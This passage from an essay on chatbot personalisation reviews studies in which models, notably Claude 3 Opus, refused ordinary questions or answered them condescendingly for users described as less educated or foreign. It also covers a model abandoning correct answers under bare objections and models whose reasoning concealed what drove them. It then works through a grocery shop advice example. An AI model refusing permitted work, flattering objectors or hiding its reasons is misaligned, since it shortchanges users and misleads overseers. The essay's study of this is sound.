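A chatbot should adapt its explanations to the user without making its answers less accurate. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, found that a description of the user could change both the explanation and its accuracy. They gave three models 1,000 multiple-choice science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions, either alone or after a short biography of the user.

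In the cleanest comparison, two biographies from the same country had the same hobbies and very similar wording, and differed only in education. The table shows the share of science questions each model got right:

| User described as | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No description | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, highly educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| American, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
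| Iranian, highly educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

Claude 3 Opus did slightly worse for the less educated American and far worse for the less educated Iranian. GPT-4's score hardly changed here, though it fell two to three points with less educated users in another of the experiments. Llama 3 did much worse with any biography. Among the Americans, it did worst for the highly educated one, so the added text seems to have lowered its score more than the user's schooling did.

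Some of Claude's lost accuracy came from refusing to answer. It refused about 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when given no biography. It declined to discuss topics such as nuclear power and anatomy with some of these users, although it answered the same questions correctly for others. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 44% of those to less educated users.

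The researchers acknowledge that the biographies were partly caricatures. One user was a Russian villager who wrote in broken English and loved fishing and old cars. In some replies, Claude seems to have mistaken the biography for a role to play. Asked about investing, for example, it answered in broken English that people in its village didn't worry about such things. This mistake can't explain every refusal, because in others Claude told users that a question seemed to lie outside their experience.

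Later studies changed the task as well as the models, so none is a direct retest. In the most reassuring one, *The Personalization Trap* (2025), telling three newer models that the user had a degree or had dropped out of high school made no significant difference to their scores on emotional reasoning. That check used only ten profiles and could have missed a modest effect. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025), however, reports that several models' scores fell by up to 25% when test questions imitated the writing of people who hadn't finished high school. Part of that drop may have occurred because the rewriting made some questions less clear.

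Other studies looked at explanations and advice, which have no single right answer. In *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026), four models gave more complex explanations to students whose profiles indicated a high income. The gap was 0.43 of a school grade in one comparison with Indian profiles. Simpler explanations may be better, but family income is a bad way to decide who needs them. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) found that a model's advice to users with low-status profiles was more hedged and used more generic terms. An AI judge also rated it less helpful, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If differences in users' judgement explain the Kenyan results, this is the wrong way round, because generic advice leaves the most for the user to work out.

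The results also depend on how the model gets information about the user. According to *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026), stating a user's background changes answers more than hinting at it through a name or earlier messages. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found that stated identity and dialect had opposite effects. The two models they tested refused more often when a user said he was Black, but almost never refused when the instructions were in African American English. The replies to dialect speakers were also less sanitised. The study covered race and nationality, not education, but it shows that tests that use written biographies may not predict how models respond in ordinary conversations.

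Educated users can get worse answers too. *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated*, an online post, describes a model that gave up right answers more readily when the person objecting seemed educated. One commenter replied that this might be the best possible behaviour, since an expert's objection deserves more weight. That is true if the expert is more likely to be right than the model. But the objections in this test contained no argument, and the model didn't recheck its working before changing its answer.

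Users may have no way of noticing such adjustments. *user awareness in frontier models*, a 2026 post comparing 24 models, reports that the models expressed less confidence and gave lower grades when the user was one particular named person. Some of the newest models tested almost never mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning, even though it changed their behaviour.

Suppose an answer fitted to a user's level is worth 5 points more to them than a standard answer, and one fitted to the wrong level is worth 10 points less. A model that guesses the level correctly 60% of the time then makes the average user 1 point worse off (0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10). Adapting helps on average only if the model is right more than two-thirds of the time. If a wrong guess leads to a refusal or a false answer, the loss is larger and the model has to be right more often.

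### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish guidelines on how their models should behave. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks models to use clear, direct language by default and allows more technical language with an expert. It lets them judge when to give an answer and when to help users work it out themselves. It also tells them not to encourage emotional reliance, which is a different problem from users following bad business advice.

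In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may just want the code, but someone who wants to improve their skills needs a different kind of help. Anthropic also tells Claude not to be condescending about people's ability to handle information or make their own decisions. Both companies revise these documents, so later versions may differ.

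These principles are sensible, but they don't give the model a way to find out whether a user can judge its advice. A struggling Kenyan owner would not, on reflection, endorse relying on an adviser that harmed the business, but neither the owner nor the chatbot would have known about the harm at the time.

### A shop owner asks how to raise sales

Suppose the owner of a small, struggling grocery shop asks a chatbot how to increase sales. A typical reply suggests discounts, social media advertising, a loyalty scheme, product bundles and better customer service. None is absurd, and an owner with healthy margins might find a good idea among them. But this owner can't tell from the list which idea suits the shop, and a discount is the easiest to try.

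In a different reply, the chatbot first asks what the owner was already thinking of doing, what the best-selling products cost to buy and what they sell for, and whether anything runs out before the next delivery. The owner answers that they were going to cut the price of cooking oil by 5%. They buy small bottles for 150 shillings and sell them for 170, and the bottles usually run out two days before the weekly delivery.

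The chatbot can now explain why the price cut is a bad idea. The cut would reduce the profit on each bottle from 20 shillings to 11.5, so the shop would have to sell 74% more bottles to make the same total profit, which it can't do if it already runs out of bottles.

It then makes one suggestion, to order six extra bottles next week. They would cost 900 shillings and bring in 120 shillings of profit if they all sold. For an owner who earns 4,000 shillings a month, doing this every week would raise that income by about 13%.

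The chatbot also explains when the suggestion would fail. The suggestion would add little if customers who can't get a small bottle already buy a large one instead. It would do harm if the owner needs the 900 shillings for rent before the oil sells, or if customers buy the oil on credit and don't pay. An owner who can't judge whether the suggestion is a good idea may still know whether these things are true.

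Finally, the chatbot proposes trying this once and counting how many bottles of each size sell. If the extra bottles haven't sold by the next delivery, the owner can order fewer. Oil keeps, so the main risk is having 900 shillings tied up for a while. Counting bottles also avoids most of the noise in total profit, although one unusual week could still mislead the owner.

This approach moves much of the filtering from the owner to the chatbot, which is an improvement only if the chatbot ranks ideas better than the owner would. A strong owner might have picked something better from the longer list, so the chatbot should also offer the other ideas, with the cost and main risk of each, to anyone who wants them.

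### How much of this has evidence behind it

The best evidence that an AI should challenge its users comes from a small trial with school students. *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (Globerson, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested Vantage, a practice tool from Google, at summer entrepreneurship camps in the United States. In Vantage, students work on a business task with simulated teammates, who offer ideas and push back when they disagree. The teammates may also propose a flawed idea to see whether the student notices, which gives direct practice in filtering. The control group had the same tasks on worksheets and could use ordinary AI tools.

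Students assigned to Vantage averaged 67.6% on their final business plans, compared with 60.5% for the control group (p = 0.047). The trial had only 52 students, 16 of them in the control group, and the teachers or volunteer judges who graded the plans may have known who used Vantage. Students who completed more of the practice tasks also scored higher, but they may have been more motivated. The researchers had hoped to compare students' skills, such as judging ideas, before and after the camp, but too few students completed both tests. So the trial doesn't show that students got better at rejecting bad suggestions, and the main results don't separate weaker students from stronger ones.

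Two tools for people starting or running businesses are closer to the shop example, but neither study had a control group. *AI That Helps Us Help Each Other* (Huang, Easterday and Gerber, 2025) describes a system that asks new founders about the risks in their plans. It passes what it learns to a human mentor, who can change the rules it uses to identify risks. One mentor and 11 founders tried it at a university incubator. It helped founders find blind spots and made meetings more focused, but its wrong diagnoses also caused problems.

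*Towards Designing for Resilience* (Romero Lauro, Gautam and Kotturi, 2026) studies BizChat, which helps small-business owners write business plans. BizChat starts from what owners already know and can take details from their existing websites, so they don't have to write a clever prompt. Thirty owners in and around a Pittsburgh community workshop used it. It helped them write in the language that funders expect, but it also raised the concern that an instant plan lets owners skip the thinking that makes planning useful. The paper therefore recommends "productive friction", which means slowing users down where they ought to think.

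The Kenyan researchers put more emphasis on the user's own expertise, but they didn't test whether weaker owners could learn to choose better advice.

| Part of the reply to the shop owner | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Asking questions first | Cao and Huang tested this as a way to estimate expertise, not to improve decisions |
| Using facts about the business | BizChat does this, but without a controlled test |
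| Challenging the owner's own idea | Globerson and colleagues found better business plans in a small trial of a tool that does this among other things |
| Choosing one suggestion for the owner | Proposal only; the Chinese tool that selected training materials is the nearest test |
| Explaining when the suggestion would fail | Proposal only |
| Suggesting a small, reversible test | Proposal only |

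A trial could give some owners the usual list and others the longer exchange, then compare the effects on weaker and stronger owners. It would need further groups to show which part of the exchange helped. For example, one group could answer the same questions about their business but receive five suggestions fitted to it instead of one. If they did as well as the owners who received one, the improvement probably came from better information rather than from having fewer suggestions to choose from.

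### Objections

Some users will find the questions patronising or annoying. In the survey of Vantage users, a quarter said they had not enjoyed it at all. One shopper in the *RecQuest* study complained that the assistant wouldn't consider everything they wanted at once. A chatbot can seem less patronising by asking everyone the same questions, keeping them about the business, and letting people skip them. Overconfident people may be the most likely to skip the questions, and they may need them most. Letting people skip is probably still better, since forcing them to answer before getting advice would drive some of them to another chatbot.

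Stereotyping is a more serious objection, because models have already given some groups worse answers. Using only facts that bear on the decision, such as stock and margins, and ignoring schooling and dialect may not prevent this, because relevant facts can also divide rich from poor. If a chatbot recommends only small, safe steps to owners without savings, it may steer them away from the kind of investment some of the stronger Kenyan owners made. It should also mention the larger options, with their cost and how much the owner could lose.

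Privacy concerns depend on which clues the chatbot uses. Typing patterns can help identify a person, and Park and colleagues warn that motor impairments or an unfamiliar device could bias a system that relies on them. Typing data improved the guesses only slightly, so there is little reason to collect it. Asking for a profit margin is less intrusive, because owners know what they are sharing and can refuse. Results of earlier advice are harder to handle privately, because the chatbot has to store them. Owners could keep their own record and paste it in when needed, though many wouldn't bother.

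The last objection is that a chatbot might withhold useful information from people it considers unable to handle it, as Claude 3 Opus did. Withholding advice can do harm, as it did to the less confident participants in the experiment on financial advice, although the adviser there was silent at random. A chatbot that has little information about its user should therefore reorder its suggestions and explain them differently before leaving any out. Someone who asks for the full list should get it, including the discount, with a calculation of how many more bottles the shop would have to sell.
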